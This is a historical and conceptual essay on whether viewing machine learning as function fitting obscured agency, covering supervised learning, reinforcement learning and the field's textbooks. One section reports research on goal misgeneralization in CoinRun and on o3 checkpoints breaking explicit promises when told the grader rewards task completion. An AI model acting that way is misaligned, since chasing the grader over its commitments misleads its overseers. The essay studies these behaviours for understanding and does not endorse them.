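# Machine learning as function fitting, and whether that view hid agency in learning systems

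## Two descriptions of a learning system: a fitted function and an agent

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. Examples include a filter that sorts spam from real mail and a program that gets better at chess by playing. Researchers have two standard ways of describing such a program. One is as a fitted function, a rule from inputs to outputs whose numbers are adjusted until its outputs match recorded examples as closely as possible. The other is as an agent, a system that selects actions for their effects and must then act in the situation those actions produced.

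In the 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred to describe learning systems as fitted functions and thought of their work as a kind of applied statistics. With that description in mind, asking what a machine wants sounds like asking the same of a regression line, the straight line a statistician fits to a scatter of points. Whether this habit hid something about learning systems is partly a historical question, but it also depends on what each description includes and leaves out.

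### Fitting a function to examples

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, each training example is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the input and $y_i$ is the correct answer. Barto and Dietterich give two typical cases in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a 2004 book chapter. In character recognition, the input is a small scanned image and the answer is one of 95 printable characters. This is classification, because the answer is a category. In credit-card lending, the input is an applicant's age, income and credit history, and the answer is the profit the lender can expect. This is regression, because the answer is a quantity.

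To fit a function, a researcher needs a family of candidate functions and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. For categories the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For quantities it is usually the squared difference between prediction and answer. Training then means finding the member $f$ of the family $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ examples:

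$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The standard name for this, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, also use, is empirical risk minimisation.

Two points are enough to do it by hand. Let the examples be (1, 2) and (2, 3), and let the family be $y = wx$, the straight lines through the origin, so that $w$ is the only adjustable number. The average squared loss is

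$$\frac{(2-w)^2 + (3-2w)^2}{2} = \frac{5w^2 - 16w + 13}{2}$$

The derivative of this expression is $5w - 8$, which is zero at the minimum, $w = 1.6$. The fitted line gives 1.6 where the answer was 2, and 3.2 where the answer was 3, for an average loss of 0.1. Setting $w = 2$ would fit the point (1, 2) exactly but raise the average loss to 0.5. At $x = 3$ the fitted line predicts 4.8.

A researcher who also allowed lines that miss the origin would have found $y = x + 1$, which fits both points with zero loss and predicts 4 at $x = 3$. The researcher can't tell from the two examples which prediction is better. That depends on new data, where a function that matches its training examples perfectly can still do badly. This failure is called overfitting. Hardt and Recht write the loss on new data as the training loss plus a "generalization gap", and much of learning theory is about when that gap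 is small.

The answers depend on the assumption that each example, old or new, is drawn independently from one fixed source. Researchers call such examples "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. The textbook illustration is a pollster who repeatedly picks a voter at random from all eligible voters. Real samples are messier, since some people don't answer the phone. The assumption matters here mainly because, if the source is fixed, the function's outputs cannot alter the next input. The prediction of 4.8 has no effect on which $x$ comes next, or on the $y$ that goes with it.

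*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example where this fails. A model uses past data to predict congestion on a network link, an operator reroutes traffic because of the prediction, and the rerouting makes the prediction false. The theory's guarantees no longer apply, because they hold only when the model does not affect what it predicts.

### Acting over time

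Reinforcement learning starts from the effects that the i.i.d. assumption leaves out. The system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, where reward is a number it receives after acting. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the information the robot has when it chooses an action, which here is only whether its battery is high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring it one, and when its battery is low it can also go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A search that starts on a high battery may run it down to low, so the robot's current action affects which choices it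 has next.

The rule by which the system picks an action in each state is its policy. Formally, a policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$; "search when high, recharge when low" is a simple one. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards, the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

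The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Take $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose that a successful search always yields two cans, and start the robot on a low battery. In one run of three steps it searches and gets away with it, searches again and runs flat, and then, rescued and recharged, searches once more. The rewards are 2, −3 and 2, and the discounted sum is 2 − 2.7 + 1.62 = 0.92. In another run it recharges first and then searches twice on a battery that stays high. The rewards are 0, 2 and 2, and the sum is 0 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42. Recharging earns nothing at the time and still comes out well ahead. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and the order flips. (These are two single runs. The expected return averages over every run that a policy could produce, weighted by probability.)

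### How far apart the descriptions are

Barto and Dietterich show that any supervised learning problem can be converted into a reinforcement learning problem by turning small losses into large rewards. There is little reason to do this, because the resulting problem is harder. The reverse conversion doesn't work in general. A reward evaluates the action that the system took without specifying the action it should have taken, so there is no $y$ to fit. An estimate of the reward could even be wrong almost everywhere and still be useful, as long as it is highest for the right action, whereas supervised learning penalises errors wherever the data fall.

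The inputs don't come from a fixed source either, because the states the robot meets depend on its own policy. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, still distinguishes reinforcement learning by the fact that actions affect later data, which breaks the i.i.d. assumption. Even with a perfect teacher, one small steering error can put a car in a position the teacher never demonstrated, leading to further errors.

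Still, a policy is a function. It takes a state and returns an action, or probabilities over actions, and training fits its adjustable numbers to samples of experience. Barto and Dietterich also make this point, after many pages on the differences. The line $y = 1.6x$ and the robot's policy are both fitted functions, so calling either one "only a fitted function" cannot by itself show that it lacks a goal.

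The word "agent" can also imply little about a system. In Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, a component that only monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the robot qualifies as a goal-seeking agent. This is largely a convention about where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. Anything the component cannot change at will belongs to the environment, which usually includes the robot's own motors. Researchers later developed stricter definitions of agency that require more than being on one side of this boundary.

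### Three things that people call a goal

People use the word "goal" for three different things. The *designer's intent* is what the people who built the system want from it. The *training objective* is the quantity that training lowers, such as the line's average loss, or raises, such as the robot's expected return. The trained system may also have a *learned aim*, an outcome that explains its behaviour and would let somebody predict what it would do if circumstances changed.

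A badly written reward makes the training objective differ from what the designer intended. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for handling this problem. The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and assumes the designer wrote it with particular training situations in mind. The system then plans cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered.

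A learned aim can differ from the training objective even when the reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the player gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin gave reward, and in every training level it sat at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The designer's intent and the training objective were both "get the coin", but "get to the end" predicts the behaviour. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A learned aim is a hypothesis about behaviour that experiments can count against. Other aims would also fit the main result, such as heading for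 the wall beside which the coin used to sit, but further experiments favoured "move right" over that one.

Sutton and Barto conflate these senses when they propose that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. Turner (2022) objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, and this can happen without the robot caring about the button.

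That argument shows only that an aim for reward does not follow from the definition of training, not that such an aim never forms. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found something close to one in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of the same version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the automated grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results do not establish whether the late version pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something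 else, but they do show that a belief about the grader explained more of the behaviour as training went on.

A system such as the line $y = 1.6x$ can also have a training objective but no learned aim. Training made the line's average squared error as small as the family allowed, so in one sense accuracy was the goal. But all the minimising took place in the training procedure, which ended before the line made its first new prediction. If the answer at $x = 3$ later changes to 9, the line still gives 4.8. A system that aimed at accuracy would have to respond to the change somehow, and the line can't, because it only multiplies by 1.6.

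*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a far more capable predictor with a related separation built in. A prediction's effects on the world do not feed back into the objective of the training run that produced the predictor, so that run never rewards a prediction for its consequences. This restricts the training objective, but in CoinRun the training objective was a poor guide to what the agent had learned, which is a reason to test the trained system as well.

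### Two claims about the fitted-function view

The charge that the fitted-function view hid agency contains two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. The *confusion claim* is that describing learning systems as fitted functions made talk of machine goals seem confused. The *delay claim* is that this description delayed recognition of agency in systems that make sequences of decisions.

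The confusion claim is about how an idea sounded to people, so the evidence is mostly what they wrote. Researchers who rejected talk of machine goals, and gave the nature of fitted functions as their reason, would support it. It would lose support if they gave other reasons, such as that the machines of the day were too weak to worry about, or if people who held the statistical view readily talked about goals. Barto and Dietterich already count against the strongest version. They called reinforcement learning a statistical process that learns a function from samples, and in the same chapter they discussed objectives from the active agent's point of view. The sense of "goal" a sceptic had in mind also matters. Someone who denied in 2005 that a spam filter has a learned aim was probably right, and if so, the statistical view did not hide an aim from them.

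The delay claim is harder to establish. It requires a case in which a system's outputs changed its later inputs, but researchers treated it as ordinary prediction and missed something important that the agent description would have revealed. It also requires some evidence that the function-fitting description caused the delay, since scarce data or slow computers could have caused it instead. Evidence that engineers knew the limits of the i.i.d. assumption but used it because it worked well enough would count against the claim.

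A field can overlook a feedback loop without overlooking an agent. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Performative Prediction* that supervised learning had so far neglected predictions that influence their own targets. That is good evidence that the field overlooked an effect. But the congestion forecast also has this effect, and nothing in it selects forecasts for their effect on traffic. The clearest support for the delay claim would be a system that selected its outputs for their effects while the people who ran it still called it a predictor.

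## From trial-and-error machines to statistical prediction, 1947 to 1999

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Alan Turing remarked that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, likes to quote this, and did so again in an interview with Tom Mitchell, who wrote an early machine learning textbook, for Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* (2026). The remark alone doesn't settle much, since a spam filter also learns from experience of a sort. Turing's 1948 report is more specific. It describes a "pleasure-pain system", in a passage quoted in Barto's retrospective article *Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Whenever the machine had no action on record for its situation, it would pick one at random and record it provisionally. A pain signal would cancel all provisional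 entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent.

Others soon built similar machines. Claude Shannon made an electromechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze, and in 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a reward-driven network of artificial neurons on a digital computer. The idea came from psychology. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from 1911, holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction followed it, and less likely if discomfort did.

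The most successful early learner was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who published an account of it in 1959. The program gave each board position $s$ a score, which was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side:

$$\text{score}(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \cdots$$

Samuel chose the features, and the program learned the weights by playing against itself. Suppose the program scores the current position at 2 and has two possible moves. The opponent's replies to the first move lead to positions scoring 5 or −1, and the replies to the second lead to positions scoring 3 or 1. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so the moves are worth −1 and 1, and the program plays the second. Samuel called that 1 the "backed-up score". The program then adjusts the weights to bring its original score of 2 closer to 1. Mitchell (2026) says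 in the lecture *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* that the program could beat Samuel after eight to ten hours of play.

The scoring rule is a fitted function in the same sense as the line $y = 1.6x$. But the program calculated the right scores itself by looking ahead, without a teacher, and its own moves affected the course of the games. Both descriptions of a learning system therefore apply to it.

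### How reward dropped out

Sutton told Mitchell that machine learning began as reinforcement learning and lost its connection to reward as researchers formalised it. As they defined the learning problem more clearly, he said, it looked more like pattern recognition, which means sorting inputs into categories using labelled examples. Sutton credited this argument to a lecture by Andrew Barto, his former supervisor and co-author, at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. UMass Amherst, which hosted the first of these conferences in August 2024, reports that Barto gave a keynote there on the subject's history. Barto makes the same case in the abstract of a later lecture, *What is So Interesting About Reinforcement Learning?* He dates the first reward-based learning machines to before the digital computer and says the approach had almost disappeared from machine learning until recently.

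Sutton and Barto founded modern reinforcement learning, so they have some interest in a history in which the rest of the field went wrong. But the papers of the time support much of that history. Farley and Clark's 1954 network learned from reward, but near the end of the paper they hoped to get it to classify and generalise, and their next paper, in 1955, was entirely about that. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network for recognising images, and the ADALINE networks of Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff followed within a few years, and both learned from examples labelled with the correct answers.

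Barto thinks many researchers didn't notice the change because they mistook error correction for trial and error. A learner needs the right answer to correct an error, and a reward doesn't provide it. Widrow and Hoff's method relied on right answers, yet they described it as a boss looking for a better worker "by trial and error". Widrow and two colleagues did study trial-and-error learning in 1973, which they called "learning with a critic", but few others took it up.

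This may explain how people could drop reward without noticing, but not why they found labelled examples so attractive. That was probably because labelled examples were useful. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, a history of data-driven prediction, traces much early pattern recognition to laboratories funded by the American military and intelligence agencies, which wanted machines that could find tanks and planes in reconnaissance photographs. In 1968 Laveen Kanal, an engineer in the field, attributed whatever success it had had to turning perception into a classification problem. By then most of these researchers no longer cared whether their networks resembled a brain.

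In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron cannot represent many simple functions, and artificial intelligence researchers turned to symbolic methods, in which programs reason with explicit rules and logic. Most of them lost interest in learning, and those who still worked on it mostly wanted programs to learn symbolic descriptions. Patrick Winston's program, for example, learned what an arch is from line drawings of arches and of things that weren't arches. Its mathematics was completely different from the perceptron's, but it also learned from examples that somebody had labelled.

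By the 1970s, reward had two rivals, only one of which was statistical. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an interview in Communications of the ACM, Sutton recalls the view of A. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, that machine learning "had lost the idea of agents that could learn". Klopf had a theory that single neurons are hedonists, each working to get more of something like pleasure, and in 1977 the Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to examine it. The project hired Barto, and Sutton joined soon afterwards. They started in the late 1970s, when symbolic AI was in fashion, and Barto told Axios in *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) that their work was "extremely unfashionable" at the time.

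What came out of the project was temporal-difference learning, a refinement of Samuel's method. Sutton explains it with an animal that presses a bar for food. Just before the food arrives the machinery makes a noise, and in time the noise itself becomes rewarding. Let $V(s)$ be the learner's prediction of future reward from situation $s$. After each step to a new situation $s'$ with reward $R$, the learner computes an error

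$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and moves $V(s)$ part of the way towards closing it. Take $\gamma = 1$, count the food as a reward of 1, start all predictions at 0, and correct half the error each time. On the first trial the food comes as a surprise, the error is 1, and $V(\text{noise})$ rises to 0.5. On the second trial the noise already predicts 0.5, so there is an error of 0.5 as soon as it sounds, and $V(\text{press})$ rises to 0.25. Credit for the food has begun to travel back to the action that produced it.

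### Learning becomes a kind of statistics

Mitchell helped to organise the first workshop on machine learning, at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. Thomas Dietterich, then a student, said in another episode of Mitchell's *Machine Learning* that it had about thirty people and about thirty completely different talks. Researchers believed that a learning problem had one right answer, usually a logical expression, and that a program failed if it found a different expression, even one that was just as accurate on the data. Machine learning was not then a statistical field, and researchers had no settled practice of keeping some examples back for a test. Dietterich did his doctorate at Stanford a hundred metres from Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who became leading figures in statistical learning. He never met them, and he doubts that he and they would have realised they were working on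 the same thing.

He dates the change to 1984, when Leslie Valiant published his theory of probably approximately correct learning. A learner now only had to find, with high probability, an answer that was nearly always right, instead of the one right answer. Researchers could then use the theory to work out how many examples were enough.

The simplest case takes a few lines. Suppose that the learner has a finite list $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and chooses any rule that fits all $m$ examples. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below $1-\epsilon$, and fits all $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}$. Since there are at most $|H|$ bad rules, the chance that any of them survives is below $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. To keep this chance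 under $\delta$ (here a probability, not the error above), it is enough that

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With 1,000 rules, an error rate of 5% and a 10% chance of failure, 185 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules requires only 14 more examples.

Raising $1-\epsilon$ to the power $m$ in this argument is valid only if the examples are independent and come from one fixed source. In his lecture, Mitchell says Valiant's paper transformed the field because this framing, with training and test examples from the same source, made theory possible. The framing also left out anything that acts, such as the can-collecting robot. Researchers could work on the theory simply because they wanted a theorem, without believing that such robots were unimportant.

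Experiments also became more statistical. Neural networks came back around this time, after researchers showed that they could train networks with several layers. Dietterich compared them with decision trees at pronouncing written English, and the networks did slightly better. He was more struck that two separate communities had been trying to solve the same abstract problem. Supervised learning, with a separate test set, became the paradigm. Researchers began to insist on unbiased measurements of accuracy, and Dietterich remembers them "basically becoming statisticians".

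Engineers had meanwhile shown that statistical prediction could be used to transcribe speech. *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how Fred Jelinek's group at IBM gave up on encoding knowledge of language. The group's model instead used the probability that one English word follows another to guess which word the speaker meant. Estimating these probabilities required a great deal of text, and the group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence.

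Vladimir Vapnik reached a similar position through theoretical work at the Institute for Control Science in Moscow in the 1960s and 1970s. At the time, most statisticians tried to model the process that generated their data. Vapnik found that this failed when each record had very many variables, and he preferred methods that are, in his words as quoted by Jones, "just looking for a function that explains the data best". In the 1990s he took this approach to Bell Labs in the United States, where he and colleagues developed support vector machines, one of the leading classification methods of the next decade. Other researchers there trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 their system was being built into commercial cheque-reading machines.

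The fitted-function description suited these problems because classifying a digit on a cheque doesn't change the digit, and transcribing speech doesn't change what the speaker has just said. It suited driving less well, because each steering command changed the next camera image, but supervised learning still produced impressive results. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a network on camera images paired with a human driver's steering commands. After about five minutes of training while somebody drove up a hill, the network could steer on that road and similar ones. On the project's longest trip, about a hundred miles of highway, it did most of the steering.

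### Data, customers and a bad name

Researchers took up statistical prediction because it produced good results, but ease of publishing and available money better explain why so many of them worked on nothing else.

The UCI repository, a shared collection of data sets at the University of California, Irvine, helped make publishing easier. A researcher could download a table of labelled examples, run a new method on it and compare the accuracy with everybody else's. Agents were harder to compare. A checkers player, for example, has to be tested in a game, because a table of recorded examples cannot react to its moves.

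The money came from companies, which had been storing customer records since the airline reservation systems of the 1960s. By the 1990s they had far more records than they could use. One researcher complained in 1998 that a large data store was close to being a "data tomb". The data mining movement promised to extract useful information from these stores with pattern recognition and applied statistics. A company with millions of purchase records wants to predict who will buy what.

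The label "artificial intelligence" also became a liability after the expert-systems boom of the 1980s collapsed. Investors and governments had put large sums into these programs, which apply hand-written rules to jobs such as diagnosis. Companies went on automating decisions with rules but called it business logic. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. The revival of neural networks mostly went by the name "machine learning."

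There is little evidence that this retreat was a main cause of the modest way researchers talked about their programs. Jelinek's group at IBM didn't think of its work as AI even before the bust. Haigh also found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the subject in large numbers. Grants got harder to win, which gave researchers a good reason to choose different words in their proposals, but we can infer little from that about what they believed.

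### Two warnings from inside the field

Some leading researchers noticed the narrowing while it was happening. *Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 1996), a short position paper for ACM Computing Surveys, divides learning tasks into one-shot decisions, such as recognising a handwritten digit, and sequential decisions, such as running a factory. In the factory example, the state includes the waiting orders and the condition of the plant, the actions change the machines' settings, and the reward counts the cost of each action and the revenue from each finished order.

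Dietterich wrote that machine learning had mostly studied one-shot decisions, which make up "a rather small portion of general intelligent behavior". He wanted the field to work out how learning fits into the design of a whole agent. This included whether an agent should have one general learning component or many specialised ones, whether learning to see and move should be separate from learning to think, and how an agent could apply what it learned on one task to the next. He was also surprised at how weak the links were between machine learning and the rest of AI, and blamed this largely on training. Machine learning needed probability and continuous mathematics, while most of computer science used discrete mathematics and many departments did not require students to study probability.

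This counts against the view that the statistical habit had made agents hard to conceive of. Dietterich was one of the people who had become statisticians, yet here he describes agents, policies and long-term reward without difficulty. He complained that too few people worked on them. He did not suggest that anybody had mistaken an existing agent for a predictor, and the delay claim depends on someone having made that mistake.

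Langley (1997) was harsher in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, an invited talk at the main American AI conference. Pat Langley did not oppose measurement, and Dietterich remembers him as especially clear-sighted about the need for separate test sets. But Langley told the conference that machine learning had become "disconnected from AI's original goal" of building complete intelligent agents. The field's methods had broadened since 1986, when most of its researchers recognised little besides logical rules and decision trees, but its tasks had narrowed. Fifteen years earlier, researchers had done considerable work on learning for language, planning and perception, whereas now they focused on making classifiers more accurate and reinforcement learning faster.

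Langley gave three reasons in a footnote. The UCI repository had made it very easy to run experiments with supervised methods. Companies interested in data mining had rewarded work on classification. Temporal-difference methods had attracted many followers because they were mathematically elegant.

The third reason doesn't fit the story in which supervised learning pushed reward aside, because Langley saw reinforcement learning as part of the problem. It dealt with "simple reactive behaviors", mostly in toy grid worlds, and he said that its mainstream methods treated each state as an independent classification problem. That is not quite fair to temporal-difference learning, which derives the value of pressing the bar from the value of the noise that follows. It better describes the finished policy, which looks up an action for the present state and has no plan. Langley preferred a system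 by John Grefenstette and colleagues that bred whole control strategies and judged each by its overall behaviour on tasks such as evading a simulated missile.

He also said that computer vision researchers had once treated understanding an image as a process of many steps, from edges to surfaces to objects, but now usually treated it as a single act of classification. Some researchers in robot control had turned it into one-step regression. He conceded that work on learning for language, vision and planning had grown, but the people doing it mostly didn't call themselves machine learning researchers, so part of the change he described was in who used the name.

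Langley, one of the field's sharpest critics, was enthusiastic about advisory systems, which make suggestions to a person, because each time the user accepts or overrides a suggestion the system gets a new training example. A few sentences later, he set aside most recommendation and information retrieval systems on the Web as simple prediction that "need not concern us here". Those systems would have the same loop, since a recommender's suggestions influence what its users choose, and so what it learns from next. This is only a small piece of evidence for the delay claim, because he was sorting systems by how many steps their tasks involved and wasn't asking what their outputs did to people.

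Langley mostly proposed institutional changes. He wanted conferences to favour researchers who put their work in a broader context over those with quick results on simple tasks, but he expected this to be difficult because many reviewers were recent graduates who had been trained to believe in their own narrow paradigm. He also wanted graduate programmes to teach planning, vision and knowledge representation alongside learning. Neither he nor Dietterich blamed the idea of a fitted function. Langley treated the complete agent as something for engineers to build, and neither of them asked whether a trained system might have aims of its own.

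### Agents in the textbooks

Research on agents had continued in the meantime. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and two students had built Soar, a single system meant to do the full range of things people do, from playing games to solving problems. In 1986 Newell, Mitchell and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped revive neural networks, taught a course on architectures for intelligent agents.

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world. They made intelligent agents the book's "unifying theme". Their definition of an agent was broad enough to include a thermostat, but only in the lowest of four classes. Agents in the highest class choose actions by their expected utility, using estimated probabilities when information is incomplete.

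The book also gave special attention to probabilistic methods. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl had shown how to represent uncertain beliefs as a network and update them as observations arrive, and many AI researchers had adopted this within a few years. Russell and Norvig treated probability as what an agent needs to act sensibly when it can't be certain. The best-known AI textbook of the decade was both more statistical and more concerned with agents than its predecessors, which makes it hard to believe that thinking statistically got in the way of thinking about agents. If something did get in the way, it must have been narrower, such as treating supervised learning as the normal case.

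In 1992 Gerald Tesauro published a backgammon program that used temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, and played nearly as well as the world's best players. Sutton regards it as the method's first successful application. Sutton and Barto spent about five years on their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Barto writes in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that they had also worked to connect the subject to control theory and other established mathematics, partly to "speak the language" of experts in those fields and win their interest.

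The book came out in 1998, and Sutton told Mitchell that reinforcement learning became a clear subfield of machine learning with its publication. That gave people who studied agents a shared literature and vocabulary. It probably also helped everyone else regard acting over time as a speciality and keep treating supervised learning as the ordinary case.

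## How machine learning described itself, 2000 to 2015

Three years after Sutton and Barto published their textbook on reinforcement learning, Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, described the rest of machine learning to other statisticians. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that takes in input variables $x$ and produces responses $y$, with something unknown inside connecting them.

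Breiman wrote that most statisticians start by guessing how nature produces a response $y$ from inputs $x$. They might assume that the response is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, estimate the weights, and then treat them as facts about nature. The alternative is to leave the process unknown and search for a function $f(x)$ that predicts $y$, judging it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman called the first approach the data modeling culture and the second the algorithmic modeling culture. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first and 2% to the second, though he cited no survey. Most of the people who had taken up the second approach weren't statisticians. He described the group as "young computer scientists, physicists and engineers plus a few aging statisticians".

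Breiman had formed this view outside the university, during thirteen years as a freelance consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to work out its structure. The input was the compound's mass spectrum, a record of how heavy its fragments are when ions break it up. Breiman used 25,000 compounds of known structure to build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and another 5,000 to test it. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. In the late 1970s he described the method to a friend, a prominent statistician, whose first question was "What's the model for the data?"

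### A forecast that could have changed the weather report

Breiman's other main example was a failure. In the 1970s the agency wanted to predict dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, so that warnings could go out earlier. Breiman had seven years of data, with more than 450 weather variables for each day. He posed the problem as finding a function from recent weather to the next day's ozone. He fitted the function on the first five years and tested it on the last two, where it gave too many false alarms.

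Most of this ozone came from car exhaust, and at the highest of three alert levels the authorities told all government workers not to drive to work. An otherwise correct forecast of a very bad day could therefore have reduced that day's ozone and turned out wrong. Breiman treats emissions as roughly constant because commuting varied by only a few percent from one weekday to the next. That was probably a fair approximation, since the two lower alert levels didn't keep those workers off the roads and the project failed before its forecasts could affect anybody.

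One of the best-known statements of the fitted-function view included a potential feedback loop that Breiman didn't discuss. His function was only a large linear regression, so it would be a stretch to say that he had overlooked an agent.

### Leaving the box closed

Breiman had good reason to be cautious about interpreting a fitted function. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting each time from different random weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data, but each gave a different picture of how the inputs mattered. If someone had trained only one of these networks and used its weights to explain nature, the explanation would have depended on the random starting weights.

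Breiman also found that the most accurate predictors were often the hardest to understand. A single decision tree is easy to read. When he showed Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal trials, one said, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each grown with some randomness. On a standard data set of letters, a forest got 3.4% wrong and a single tree got 12.4% wrong. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, and he advised researchers to get accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

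Jones calls this a culture of prediction and describes it as instrumentalist, meaning that people value a model for what it can do and care less about whether it is true. This could lend some support to the confusion claim, because a researcher who ranks systems by test error alone has little occasion to ask whether any of them has a learned aim. But that researcher need not think the question makes no sense. Breiman wanted to look inside the box eventually, and he devoted a late section of the paper to getting information out of it.

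### What the textbooks covered

Many students learned the subject from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, first published in 2001, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, all professors of statistics at Stanford. In the second chapter, *Overview of Supervised Learning*, they say that regression and classification can both "be viewed as a task in function approximation".

This is easy to see for regression, where the answer is already a number. For classification, they use 200 simulated points on a plane, 100 blue and 100 orange. They code blue as 0 and orange as 1, then fit a linear function of the two coordinates to these codes by least squares, as if the codes were quantities. The function's values form a surface over the plane, and a new point counts as orange if the surface's height there is above 0.5. The places where the height is exactly 0.5 form a straight line across the plane,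 with some of the simulated points of each colour on the wrong side.

The book calls this outlook the "function-fitting paradigm". *Situated Bayes* (2025), a critical essay on statistical reasoning in machine learning, takes the phrase from the book. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a retrospective, also treats function approximation as the common feature of the many supervised methods of the 1980s and 1990s. The label is therefore fair, and practitioners applied it to themselves.

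The second edition of *The Elements of Statistical Learning* has 18 chapters, none of them about reinforcement learning. Four chapters were new, on random forests, combinations of models, networks of related variables, and data with more variables than examples. The preface explains that directed graphical models, one way of representing how variables depend on each other, were left out for lack of space. It doesn't explain the omission of reinforcement learning, apparently because no explanation seemed necessary.

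Bishop, in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, the other standard text, published in 2006, starts with polynomial curve fitting. This is the first worked example, on page 4, and the task is to choose the weights in

$$y(x) = w_0 + w_1 x + w_2 x^2 + \cdots + w_M x^M$$

so that the curve passes close to a set of points. Bishop comes back to curve fitting twice in the same chapter, once probability is available, and to polynomial regression again more than 300 pages later. None of the book's 14 chapters, and none of their listed sections, has reinforcement learning as its subject. One chapter is called "Sequential Data", but it covers models of sequences that unfold by themselves, such as hidden Markov models, which engineers used for speech. About ten pages deal with decision theory, and they are about single decisions: how to assign an input to a class so as to minimise the expected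 loss, and when to decline to assign it at all.

Mitchell's 1997 textbook had defined machine learning more broadly, as the study of "computer algorithms that improve automatically through experience", which covers the can-collecting robot as well as the spam filter. Its first worked example was a program that learns to play checkers, much like Samuel's, and it had a chapter on reinforcement learning.

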